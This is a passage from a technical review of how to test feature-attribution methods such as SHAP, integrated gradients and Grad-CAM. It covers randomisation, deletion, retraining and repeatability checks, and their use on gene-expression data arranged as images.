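The correct answer is certain for the hand-set network, but the network isn't typical. Its detectors respond to one exact colour and not to a shade one unit away, while training usually produces more gradual responses. Such abrupt functions may be unusually hard for methods that follow gradients or straight lines between two inputs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not fully resemble a trained network, and they did not test transformers.

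They also used the known answers to check insertion, a popular test of explainers that inserts pixels in order of their scores and measures how the network's output changes. Insertion's ranking of the explainers had a correlation of 0.42 with their true ranking, which fell to 0.02 when the researchers made the network behave unpredictably on unfamiliar colours. For deletion, which removes pixels instead, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. Altered images can therefore distort the test's results as well as the explainer's scores.

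*XAI-Units* (Zhang and Dejl, 2025) evaluates attribution methods with unit tests, each aimed at one kind of model behaviour, such as interactions between features, contributions that cancel each other, or outputs that jump abruptly. Separate tests make it easier to trace a failure to its cause than one overall score does.

#### Fitting the features to the network

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues generated features to suit a network already trained on photographs, rather than building a network around known features. They started with an image of random noise and optimised the pixels in two patches so that one activated class A and the other activated class B. The second patch barely changed the class A score, whether or not the first was present. As a whole, it was therefore a null player for class A and should have received no credit.

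The researchers generated 1,000 such images and measured the credit each method gave the null patch relative to its total credit. A good method should score near zero. DeepSHAP scored 1.03, the worst of nine methods. Integrated gradients scored 0.53, Grad-CAM scored 0.14, and Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves a prediction, scored 0.05. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that the methods that did badly may treat every feature in the image as important.

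DeepSHAP also distinguished poorly between classes. In another test, a single patch affected the score for class A but not class B, yet DeepSHAP's maps for the two classes had a correlation of 0.93. If this also happens in a tissue classifier, similar maps for two tissues would be weak evidence that the network uses the same genes for both.

These results may overstate how often DeepSHAP credits irrelevant pixels. Removing the patches changed the output by about 7% on average, and the guarantee applies only to the patch as a whole. Some pixels in a null patch may raise the score for class A while others lower it, and a method that scores single pixels could correctly credit both. The images are also unlike photographs. Khakzar and colleagues reply that an attribution method should identify contributions correctly for any input, however unusual.

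### From synthetic data to real tissue

A failure on synthetic data is usually more informative than a success. If an explainer can't find a simple planted signal, biologists have little reason to trust it with a complicated one, unless the test has some peculiarity that real data lack. A success shows only that the explainer works for signals of that form and strength, in a network like the one tested.

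The lesion benchmark is among the more realistic, but Oliveira and colleagues point out that the distinction between its two lesion types has no immediate physiological basis. Separating healthy from diseased brains would have been a more natural task, but it is hard to define which pixels make a brain healthy. Real lesions can also have gradual borders and appear alongside other signs of age or disease, which a network could use instead of the lesions.

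Oliveira and colleagues avoided lesions marked by experts because an expert may overlook an informative feature, and a map that highlights it would then count as wrong. They still recommend tests on annotated scans as a complement, since realistic synthetic MRI is very hard to generate.

Results from pictures apply least directly to gene expression values arranged in a square. A T-shape or a lesion is a group of neighbouring pixels, but the genes that matter may lie anywhere on the square. An edge filter is also meaningless as a comparison for such data. Batch effects, however, are a counterpart to the correlated backgrounds.

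A planted test for such a grid can use real expression data. The analyst randomly assigns each sample to one of two groups, so the groups differ biologically only by chance. The analyst then raises the expression of 20 chosen genes in one group, trains the network to predict the group, and counts how many of those genes are among the 20 with the highest SHAP values. With 18,884 genes, a random ranking would find 0.02 of them on average.

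Because this design keeps the natural correlations between genes, an untouched gene that normally varies with one of the 20 could act as a suppressor and receive credit. The analyst can repeat the test with smaller increases, or with pairs of genes that matter only together, to find where SHAP stops recovering the planted genes. The size and form of a real disease signal are unknown, so the analyst has to judge which test it most resembles.

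## Randomisation, deletion and repeatability tests

Analysts can also test an attribution on real data without planting a known answer in the data or knowing the biology. They change one thing, such as the network's weights or part of its input, and check whether the attribution or the prediction responds as it should.

| Test | What the analyst changes | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Weight randomisation | The network's weights | The attribution changes |
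| Label shuffling | The training labels, before retraining | The attribution changes |
| Deletion | The top-ranked features of one input | The prediction falls faster than with random features |
| Insertion | A blank input, adding top-ranked features first | The prediction rises faster than with random features |
| Removal and retraining | The top-ranked features of all samples, before retraining | Accuracy falls more than after random removal |
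| Repetition | The random seed, architecture or background samples | The ranking stays similar |

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced both randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map is an image that shows each pixel's score. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map after each step. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it fitted more than 95% of them. Such a network can only memorise its training images, so it does no better than guessing on new ones.

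Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients to give sharper pictures, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers had random weights. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge filter.

The outline of a bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the rank correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began.

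The outline remains when the weights are randomised because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, and random weights change only the gradient. DeepSHAP and GradientExplainer multiply by the same difference, so an untrained network can give large absolute scores to genes whose expression is far from the baseline. For example, in a linear model with independent, normally distributed random weights, a gene 5 units from its baseline gets a larger absolute score than a gene 1 unit away 87% of the time. Biologists who rank genes by average absolute SHAP value should therefore run the randomisation test on that ranking rather than on signed scores, which pass more easily.

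SHAP methods have mostly passed these tests in the few published results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFTShap maps change when the weights are randomised, although the outcome depends on how this is done. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), which introduced a Shapley method for images called h-Shap, reported that h-Shap and all the methods compared with it passed when tested on synthetic images.

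#### Problems with the weight test

Passing the weight test is weak evidence, because pure noise passes it. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed this for SSIM (structural similarity), a common measure of how alike two pictures are. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the similarity very low and the test result excellent. The test therefore favours methods with noisy maps, such as plain gradients. In deletion tests, by contrast, Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients.

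They also showed that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the later layers have random weights. If the early layers do not respond to a pixel, no later layer can, and by the null-player axiom its Shapley value is zero both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip layers, the scores for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original scores after a single layer was randomised. An analyst should therefore check how much the predictions have changed before expecting the map to change.

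The result also depends on the task. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so trained and untrained networks can reasonably have similar maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks without this problem. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed this one. It highlighted the correct object for each network, and both maps differed from an untrained network's. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation must depend on the model, but doubt that the randomisation test is strict enough to choose between methods.

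#### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two revisions. The smooth version averages each map over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, so that noise in the maps counts for less. The efficient version randomises all the weights at once and measures the change in the map's complexity:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

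Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map for the randomised network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many values. A faithful map should become more complex when the network is randomised, so $q$ should be positive.

Hedström and colleagues applied the tests to ten methods, including GradientSHAP, on photographs and small pictures of digits and clothes. Every method's maps changed at least somewhat, so all ten passed the yes-or-no test, but none did well in absolute terms and none was consistently the best. They also rated the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. Every version scored between 0.52 and 0.74, and the revised versions usually scored higher than the original. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) found that Grad-CAM's scores barely varied on the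 original and revised tests, and concluded that the tests do not suit that method.

The efficient version has a serious limitation for gene lists because a histogram records how many genes have each score, but not which genes. If randomisation gave the same set of scores to different genes, $q$ would be zero even if the top of the list had changed entirely. The rank correlation between gene scores would detect this change.

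#### Use on medical and veterinary data

A rank correlation is easier to interpret beside a reference value. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* used the correlation between maps of two different images. For two of its networks, one method clearly passed the test, because the correlation between its original and randomised maps fell below this level. Maps from another method, LeGrad, kept a correlation above 0.93 with the originals when only the network's last block was randomised, even though the predicted class changed in a third to two thirds of the images. These maps therefore revealed little about the network's decisions. LeGrad's maps did change when the researchers randomised the whole network.

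*Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read electrocardiograms, randomised a network that detects atrial fibrillation. For most attribution methods, the correlation between the new maps and the originals fell in step with the network's accuracy and reached almost zero. It fell more slowly for plain gradients, SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) and guided backpropagation, and did not quite reach zero. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* uses untrained networks as a control, comparing how often a map's peak falls on the target for networks with random weights and for three networks trained with different seeds. If the untrained networks did nearly as well, the trained networks' success would not be evidence of learning.

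In *LAYER*, a study of low back pain, a method passes if the average size of its scores drops significantly after randomisation. This test would be too lenient for SHAP, because the efficiency axiom makes SHAP values shrink whenever a random network's output varies less than the trained network's, even if their ranking stays the same.

If a ranking hardly changes when the predictions become random, it reflects the input more than the model. A ranking that does change may still highlight the wrong genes. A map that fails this test can also look right to an expert. Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*, found that guided backpropagation performed consistently well when they compared its maps with clinicians' markings of eye disease. An edge-like map can match a lesion with a visible border regardless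 of what the network has learned.

### Deletion and insertion

Deletion tests whether the prediction depends on the features with the highest scores. The analyst replaces the top 1% of features with stand-in values, runs the network, replaces the next 1%, and so on, then plots the output. The faster the output falls, the better the ranking. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the top features first, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly. The usual summary is the area under the curve, which is roughly the average output over all steps.

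In the earlier example, $f = 2a + bc$ with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros, SHAP ranks $a$ first, then $b$ and $c$. Deleting the features in that order lowers the output from 3 to 1, then to 0, where it stays after the third deletion. The average of the three outputs after deletion is 0.33. Deleting $b$, then $c$, then $a$ gives outputs of 2, 2 and 0, which average 1.33.

Researchers should run the test on every sample, not only on attractive examples. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* does so for all 47 patients in its test set, alongside insertion and weight randomisation. It states that these measures assess the internal consistency of the model and its explanations, and are not evidence that the maps identify clinically meaningful structures. Ayhan and colleagues also deleted the areas that clinicians had marked, which shows how much the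 network depends on what an expert would look at.

The main objection to deletion is that it produces off-manifold inputs. Suppose an analyst sets the 100 top-scoring genes in a liver sample to zero and the score for "liver" collapses. The deletion may have removed the evidence the network used, or the network may be responding unpredictably to a combination of silent genes that no tissue has. Deleting 100 random genes is only a partial control, because many of them will already have been nearly silent, so the altered sample is closer to a real one. Such unpredictable behaviour made insertion almost useless in Zhang and colleagues' test with hand-set weights.

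A test that uses the same replacement value as the attribution can also miss the attribution's errors. With a baseline of zero, SHAP gives no credit to silent genes, and a deletion test that sets genes to zero cannot reveal the omission because it leaves silent genes unchanged. Repeating the test with different replacement values, such as expression values from other samples, would show whether the network uses low expression as evidence.

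### Retraining after removal

One answer to the off-manifold objection is to retrain the network on the altered data, so that such inputs fall within its training distribution. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as ROAR (remove and retrain), according to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025). The analyst computes attributions for every sample, removes the top-scoring features from the training and test data, trains a new network and measures its accuracy. If the attributions are good, accuracy should fall further than it does after random removal.

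Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better than removing inputs at random. Cai and colleagues attribute much of this to information that remains after the removal. If two genes carry the same information and the network uses only one, a faithful attribution causes that gene to be removed, and the network trained after the removal learns to use the other.

Cai and colleagues proved that removal can make a feature more useful when its score is negative in some samples. Suppose a gene is active in 30 liver samples and 70 kidney samples, and the network treats it as evidence for kidney. Its score is positive in the kidney samples, so the analyst removes it there, but it stays in the liver samples, where its score is negative. Before the removal, 30% of the samples with the gene active were liver. Afterwards all of them are, so the retrained network can recognise those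 liver samples perfectly.

Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top-scoring features, removing the rest and checking how much accuracy remains. They compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on three sets of small images with 90% of the pixels removed. Under ROAR, which removes the top-scoring pixels, all three methods did worse than random removal. When they kept the top pixels instead, integrated gradients was consistently the best. Retraining only the network's final layer on a tenth of the data gave similar rankings and was about 100 times faster than full retraining. However, they had theoretical reasons to expect integrated gradients to do best, and partly judged the tests by whether it did, so its success is not independent evidence for the method.

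Integrated gradients also failed on one large network, a transformer called SwinT, where its ranking was no better than random. Positive and negative contributions may have cancelled. For $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ at (1,1), with a baseline of (0,0), integrated gradients assigns zero to both features, although changing either one alone changes the output. Exact Shapley values are also zero here, since each feature adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second.

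On a gene grid, the analyst can avoid the leak from negative scores by removing the same genes from every sample. Removing the top genes may still reduce accuracy only slightly, because many other genes can carry the same information. Keeping only the top genes is a more sensitive test, which Withnell and colleagues used when they retrained their network on 20 of them. Both tests measure how well genes predict the label in a new network, so a good result is more direct evidence that the genes are associated with the label than that the original network used them.

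### Repeating the analysis

A repeatability test should change one source of variation at a time:

- Sampling noise: run KernelSHAP or GradientExplainer again on the same network, sample and background.
- Background: draw another random set of background samples from the same group. Switching from random tissue to healthy tissue asks a different question, so a changed ranking is not an error.
- Seed: train the same design again with different random starting weights.
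- Architecture: change the number or size of the layers.
- Data: train on a different subset of samples or, better, on an independent dataset.

The simplest measure of agreement is the overlap between two lists. Two lists of 50 genes drawn at random from 18,884 share 0.13 genes on average, so even a small overlap can be far above chance. Kendall's tau uses the whole ranking. It is the number of gene pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

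A weighted version of tau counts disagreement near the top of the ranking more heavily, which suits biologists who intend to follow up only the first few genes. A common choice weights each pair of genes, at ranks $r$ and $s$, by $1/r + 1/s$. With four genes, swapping either the top two or the bottom two gives an ordinary tau of 0.67, but the weighted tau is 0.52 for the top swap and 0.81 for the bottom swap.

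#### SHAP rankings in influenza data

In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) tested the repeatability of DeepSHAP on measurements of proteins, lipids and metabolites (small molecules) in human lung cells. One dataset had 60 samples, either uninfected or infected with H1N1 influenza. The other had 120 samples from uninfected cells and cells infected with three strains of H7N9. The network processed each type of molecule in its own branch of fully connected layers, then combined the branches. These networks did not take images, but image networks are also trained from random starting weights.

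The researchers trained ten networks for each setting and compared the rankings. Even molecules with the best average ranks sometimes fell from the top 1% to the middle. Others usually ranked very low but occasionally reached the top, so an analyst who trained only one network could have reported them as important. Yet in the H1N1 experiments that used all three types of molecule, every network separated the classes perfectly on new samples, so high accuracy did not guarantee a repeatable ranking.

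They also added up to 4,000 columns of random numbers to the metabolite data. As they added more columns, the weighted tau between the original and new rankings of the real molecules fell steadily. When the protein layers began with 128 units, enlarging the metabolite branch and shrinking the protein branch made the ranking more stable but reduced the network's accuracy. When the protein layers began with 512 units, the ranking was more stable if the layer sizes were left unchanged, so the experiments give no simple rule for choosing them.

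Claborne and colleagues trained random forests on only the top 10% of molecules. On the H7N9 data, the networks had an average AUC (a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.71 or 0.76, depending on how they combined the branches. The forests scored 0.75 and 0.71. However, the top 10% is about 430 molecules, and the researchers compared it with all molecules instead of a random 10%. A random selection might have done almost as well, because infection changes many molecules at once.

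#### Interpreting stable and unstable rankings

A stable ranking shows only that chance in training or sampling had little effect on it, and the ranking can still be wrong every time. An edge filter gives the same map of an image whichever network is being explained, and if a batch effect separates patients from controls, every retrained network may use it to tell them apart.

An unstable ranking can be correct for each network, because retrained networks may rely on different genes from an interchangeable group. The analyst can check for this by adding up the scores of strongly correlated genes. If the group totals are stable across networks, only the distribution of scores within each group varies. If the totals also vary widely, the networks may rely on different biology or may be fitting noise, which is a particular risk with 60 samples and more than 5,000 molecules.

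The group that proposed Explanation Verification also wrote a review, *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024). They recommend using several explanation methods and settings and reporting a measure of stability for each. They note that different methods have picked different top genes from gene expression data for the same tissue classification. When methods conflict, they advise testing each against known biology or new experiments. They also warn against showing only the examples that match earlier findings, and recommend measuring agreement over the whole dataset. In one study they describe, Washburn and colleagues averaged the scores of DNA bases over ten rounds of five-fold cross-validation, in which a network trains on four fifths of the data at a time.

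### A label-shuffling test for a gene list

Label shuffling can also test a specific biological finding. Suppose an analyst has expression data on 10,000 genes from 100 patients and 100 controls. The analyst arranges the genes in a 100 by 100 grid, trains a network on these grids, ranks the genes by average absolute SHAP value and takes the top 50. Eight of them belong to an inflammation pathway with 200 genes. A random list of 50 genes would contain one on average (50 × 200 / 10,000). The usual enrichment analysis, which tests whether a list contains more genes from a pathway than expected by chance, gives a p-value below 0.00001.

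That p-value assumes that, without a real signal, every gene is equally likely to reach the top 50. SHAP rankings may violate this, because genes whose expression varies widely can get large absolute scores from any network. To find out what the same analysis produces when there is no link to the disease, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Shuffle the labels "patient" and "control" among the 200 samples.
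2. Train a new network of the same design until it fits the shuffled labels as well as the original fitted the real ones. If the original list was an average over five seeds, use five seeds here too.
3. Compute SHAP values in the same way. If the background was the controls, use the samples now labelled as controls.
4. Take the top 50 genes and count the members of the pathway.
5. Repeat with new shuffles until there are 99 counts.

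Suppose the shuffled lists contain four pathway genes on average, and seven of the 99 contain eight or more. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1 + 7}{1 + 99} = 0.08$$

The original list counts as one of the 100, so 1 appears in both places. This analysis often finds several pathway genes even when the labels are meaningless, so finding eight is less remarkable than it seemed when compared with the one expected in a random list.

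If none of the 99 shuffled lists reached eight, the p-value would be 0.01, the smallest that 99 shuffles can give. That would be reasonable evidence that the enrichment depends on the labels, provided the analyst had chosen the pathway in advance. The same p-value would be weak evidence about a single gene picked from the list, since about 100 of 10,000 genes would reach it by chance. Ersavas and colleagues needed 9 minutes to train a network on tumour data, and at that rate 100 networks would take 15 hours.

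The shuffling also has to respect the structure of the data. If some people contributed several samples, all of one person's samples should share a label after shuffling. If one batch contains mostly patients and another mostly controls, shuffling across batches breaks the label's link with batch as well as with disease, so a list driven entirely by batch effects could pass. Shuffling only within each batch avoids this error by preserving the link with batch. But if all the patients are in one batch and all the controls in another, shuffling within batches changes nothing, and disease and batch effects are indistinguishable in these data.

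## Comparison with known genes and pathways

A gene list that depends on the real labels can still disagree with what biologists know about the tissue or disease, so most studies also compare the two. The usual methods are differential expression analysis of the same data and enrichment analysis against catalogues such as the Gene Ontology (GO), which records gene functions. Both measure plausibility, and they can show at most that the high-scoring genes are associated with the label.

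Researchers often conclude more than this. *A novel explainable AI for revealing determinants of cancer drug response* (2026), for example, typically takes the 50 genes with the highest SHAP values for a drug and tests them for pathway enrichment. For drugs that block the protein PI3K, the enriched pathways included PI3K's own signalling pathway, and the paper presents this match as a mechanistic interpretation of the model's predictions. The value of such a match depends on how often a gene list with no biological meaning would produce one.

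### Differential expression and the base rate

Yap and colleagues made one of the most detailed comparisons for a convolutional network, using their folded square of 18,884 genes as input. They set aside 50 samples from each of 47 tissues for testing and trained on the rest. They added synthetic samples to bring every tissue to about 750 training samples, including one kidney tissue that had only 35 real ones. They then ran GradientExplainer with the training set as the background.

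For each tissue, Yap and colleagues ranked genes from highest to lowest by their median SHAP value over the correctly classified test samples. The top 103 genes for each of the 47 tissues made 4,841 entries, which included 2,423 different genes because tissues shared some of them. Yap and colleagues chose 103 because about half of the entries were different genes at that rank, so the cut-off has no biological basis.

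For comparison, they tested each tissue against the average of the others with edgeR, a standard differential expression program. They counted a gene as differentially expressed if its expression differed more than 16-fold and the false discovery rate (the expected share of false positives) was below 1%.

Of the 2,423 SHAP genes, 2,389 (98.6%) were differentially expressed in at least one tissue. Of all 18,884 genes, 7,854 (42%) met the same criterion, so a random list of 2,423 would contain about 1,008 such genes. The comparison also ignores which tissue a gene was chosen for, so a gene with a high SHAP value for thyroid counts as a match even if edgeR found it differentially expressed only in testis.

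Comparing the lists tissue by tissue avoids that problem. EdgeR found 30,532 genes across the 47 tissues, counting repeats, or about 650 per tissue.

| Where edgeR had to find the gene | SHAP entries or genes that matched | Expected from random genes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In any tissue | 98.6% | 42% | 2.4 |
| In the same tissue | 72% | 3.4% | 21 |

The lower percentage is therefore the stronger evidence, but it is an average over very different tissues. The overlap was 100% in testis, where edgeR found the most genes with raised expression, and under 25% at the junction between the oesophagus and the stomach. The network classified only 58% of samples from that junction correctly and another 38% as the muscle layer of the oesophagus. A gene that separates these two similar tissues may have an expression level close to the average across all the other tissues, so edgeR's comparison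 could easily miss it.

Of the 4,841 entries, 1,342 did not match. Of these, 98.3% were statistically significant but differed less than 16-fold. Dropping the 16-fold requirement would raise the agreement to 99.5%, but it would probably also raise the base rate a lot, because very small differences are significant with thousands of samples.

Yap and colleagues suggest that the genes found only by SHAP may also be meaningful, as subtle signals that differential expression analysis misses. That is possible, but no result could count against SHAP if we treat its agreement with differential expression analysis as validation and any disagreement as discovery.

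### Agreement without training

Random genes are a weak control because even an untrained network can give high scores to genes whose expression is far from the background (see the section on randomisation). When the background contains all tissues, the genes that edgeR reports have expression far from it.

If 650 of the 18,884 genes are 5 units from the background in one tissue and the rest are 2 units away, a linear model with independent, normally distributed random weights will place about 76 of the 650 among the 103 highest-scoring genes, on average. That is 74% of the 103, close to the 72% that Yap and colleagues found with a trained network. If the other genes were only 1 unit from the background, almost all of the top 103 would be among the 650.

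These distances are invented, so the calculation shows that a high overlap can arise even if training makes no difference, but not that this happened in the real study. A stricter control would repeat the whole comparison with a network that has random weights or was trained on shuffled labels.

Enrichment analysis has the same weakness. Yap and colleagues found that the genes ranked highly only for thyroid were enriched for iodine transport and thyroid hormone production. Those ranked highly only for the atrial appendage of the heart were enriched for muscle fibre development and the signalling that conducts the heartbeat. These are the right functions, but any list of genes unusually active in the thyroid would probably be enriched for thyroid hormone production, whatever method produced it. The full SHAP and edgeR lists were also enriched for similar pathways.

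Yap and colleagues also looked up the genes' proteins in STRING, a database of protein interactions. For every tissue, the SHAP genes had more interactions than expected by chance. However, the researchers used all of STRING's sources, including co-expression, so two genes that are active in the same tissue can count as interacting partly because they are active together.

### A second dataset and a clustering test

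To test whether the rankings were stable, Yap and colleagues explained the same network's predictions on 126 samples of 21 tissues from another collection, the Human Protein Atlas. For matching tissues, the two lists of 103 genes had between 20 and 63 genes in common, with a median of 41, compared with an average of 0.6 for two random lists. The network therefore relied on many of the same genes in samples from a different source, although about 60% of the list changed in a typical tissue. Because the network was not retrained, this does not test whether a retrained network would use those genes.

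Finally, Yap and colleagues tested how well the genes separate tissues without the network. They used UMAP, which places similar samples close together on a plane, then divided the 2,350 test samples into 47 clusters. They scored the clusters by V-measure, which is 1 if every cluster contains a single tissue and every tissue falls in a single cluster.

| Genes used | Number of genes | V-measure |
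|---|---|---|
| SHAP genes | 2,423 | 0.850 |
| EdgeR genes | 7,854 | 0.842 |
| All genes | 18,884 | 0.836 |
| Random genes, ten sets | 2,423 each | 0.824 to 0.834 |

The SHAP genes were best at telling tissues apart, but random genes did almost as well. Tissues differ in so many genes that nearly any large set can distinguish them. Yap and colleagues describe the differences as not significant, yet they report a p-value below 0.000001 from a separate test against 100 random sets. With only 100 sets, a p-value that small depends on the assumptions of their t-test.

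The test also favoured SHAP because the researchers had selected the SHAP genes using the tissue labels of the same samples they then clustered. Clustering the Human Protein Atlas samples would have been a fairer test.

### Equally accurate networks with different genes

If several networks predict equally well but have different top genes, matching known biology becomes a way to choose between them. In *Assessment and Optimization of Explainable Machine Learning Models Applied to Transcriptomic Data*, Zhao, Shao and Asmann (2022) compared eight explainers on two kinds of network. They used 27,417 samples from 82 normal tissues, tumours and cell lines, with 19,241 genes. The convolutional networks took the genes as a 144 by 144 grid, while the simpler networks, with a single hidden layer of 128 units, took them as a plain list. Median accuracy was 97.2% for the convolutional networks and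 97.8% for the simpler ones.

Zhao and colleagues also tried arranging the genes in the grid in several orders, including their order along the chromosomes. The order didn't affect accuracy, but it changed which genes ranked in the top 100. So two analysts who arrange the same genes differently could train equally accurate networks and follow up different genes.

Most methods gave different lists even when they explained the same network repeatedly. But Zhao and colleagues had deliberately left dropout on, which set a random quarter of the values in one layer to zero in each run. Dropout is a training technique that software normally switches off afterwards. Without it, plain gradients, or DeepLIFT with a fixed baseline, would give the same scores every time. These results are therefore little evidence of how repeatable the explainers are in ordinary use. Most methods became more consistent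 when the researchers averaged 20 to 40 repeats, as one would expect if dropout was the source of the noise.

Averaging over many trained networks made the top genes further consistent. For most explainers of the simpler networks, more than 90% of the top 100 genes then stayed the same from one set of networks to another.

| Averaged networks | Explainers | Top 100 genes that are liver-specific | Enriched functions |
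|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | DeepLIFT, DeepLiftShap, integrated gradients, input × gradient | About 70% | Mostly specific to each tissue |
| Simpler | Plain gradients, guided backpropagation | Under 10% | Similar in every tissue |
| Convolutional | The same four as in the first row, and guided backpropagation | Under 10% | None |

On the simpler networks, the four methods that matched well all multiply by the gene's expression or by its difference from a baseline, while the two that matched poorly do not. We would expect this pattern if the multiplication itself favours tissue-specific genes. Nearly half of the top genes in the first row were also among the 100 most highly expressed genes in liver. But multiplication cannot be the whole explanation, because the same four methods matched poorly on the convolutional networks.

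Zhao and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are harder to interpret because they are more complex. Another possible reason is that their network averages the strength of each pattern over the whole grid before classifying a sample, which discards most of the information about where the pattern occurred. That suits photographs, where a dog may be anywhere in the picture, but on a gene grid the position identifies the gene. Yap and colleagues trained a network that kept the positions, and most of its top genes were differentially expressed in the right tissue. The poor match may therefore come from this design rather than from convolutional networks in general.

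Two other differences complicate the comparison. Zhao and colleagues averaged convolutional networks that had different gene orders, which reduced the share of tissue-specific genes for most explainers. They also used an all-zero baseline for the convolutional networks but simulated samples based on average expression for the simpler ones, choosing each baseline because it gave the most reproducible scores. The baselines cannot fully explain the change, because input × gradient does not use one and also went from a good match to a poor one.

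### Choosing an explainer because its genes look right

Zhao and colleagues recommend the combination in the first row of the table because its genes fit prior knowledge about tissues. This is a reasonable way to find known tissue markers. But once an analyst has chosen a method because it matches known biology, the match is no longer evidence that the method is correct.

Plain gradients and guided backpropagation on the simpler networks put about 20 transcription factors, which are proteins that control the activity of other genes, in the top 100. A random list would contain about nine. In liver, the recommended methods found fewer than expected by chance. A biologist who expected a tissue's identity to depend on its regulators could have argued that the gradient methods were the ones that worked, and chosen them instead.

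When Zhao and colleagues compared normal tissues with tumours, 40% to 80% of the top genes from DeepLIFT on the simpler networks were differentially expressed, about twice as many as expected by chance. One was *GPC3*, which ranked highly for liver cancer but not for normal liver. It is often much more active in liver cancer and is a target for diagnosis and treatment. The comparison with chance is better evidence than this example, because there are many opportunities to find a gene with a known link to cancer in a list of 100.

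#### SHAP and Grad-CAM on myeloma cells

The problem is more serious when two explainers disagree completely about the same network. In *Patient classification using single-cell RNA-sequencing data with deep learning convolutional neural networks*, Oulas, Karathanasis and colleagues (2026) introduced DeepCellify, which uses IGTD to turn each cell's gene expression into a 30 by 30 image, and applied it to multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells that make antibodies. The network learned to distinguish the cells of 42 patients in early, symptomless stages from those of seven newly diagnosed patients with symptoms. Each cell took its patient's label, and a majority vote of each patient's cells decided the diagnosis.

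The best network for a single cell type used B cells and correctly identified four of the seven patients with symptoms and nearly all of the others. Oulas and colleagues explained its predictions with Grad-CAM and SHAP. Several of the top 40 Grad-CAM genes help cells fold proteins or cope with a build-up of unfolded ones. Myeloma cells depend on these processes because they produce large amounts of antibody. SHAP and Grad-CAM shared no top genes, and the pathways enriched among the SHAP genes did not match the main myeloma themes. Oulas and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM had performed better and suggested that correlations within the pictures had made the SHAP scores noisy.

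The conclusion may be right, but the argument is circular as a test of the explainers. It assumes that the network uses genes known to matter in myeloma, when the explanation was meant to show whether it does. With only seven patients in one class, the network could have learned something else their samples had in common, such as how a laboratory had processed them, and a faithful attribution would then look implausible.

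A deletion test could compare the two methods without that assumption. It would remove the top 40 pixels from each method, and 40 random pixels as a control, and measure how much the model's output changes. However, removing pixels could distort the result by creating inputs unlike the data the model was trained on.

Oulas and colleagues also found that the Grad-CAM genes shared several themes with a differential expression analysis. But that analysis compared cells that the network had classified as symptomatic with cells that it had classified as early-stage, rather than comparing patients by diagnosis. Genes that the network relied on, and genes that varied with them, would tend to differ between those groups even if they had nothing to do with myeloma. Some agreement was therefore likely.

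The mapping from pixels to genes is also uncertain. The researchers' files did not include IGTD's final arrangement, so they approximated it from another file, which they list as an important limitation. If the approximation is wrong, both lists contain the wrong genes. A deletion test on pixels would be unaffected because it does not require gene names.

### Enrichment from the layout alone

The layout of the image could also explain why the genes Grad-CAM highlighted were enriched for known pathways. Grad-CAM works on the coarse grid of a late layer, so it tends to highlight whole patches. Because IGTD places genes with similar expression together, a patch anywhere in the image may contain many genes from one pathway.

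Suppose 45 of the 900 genes in a 30 by 30 picture belong to one pathway and form a block of 5 rows by 9 columns near the centre. A random list of 40 genes contains two of them on average, and fewer than one such list in 10,000 contains at least 10. But if the 40 genes form a patch of 5 rows by 8 columns, the patch can lie in 598 places, and in 74 of these it covers at least 10 of the pathway's genes. Standard enrichment analysis would therefore give a p-value below 0.0001 for a result that a randomly placed patch produces about one time in eight.

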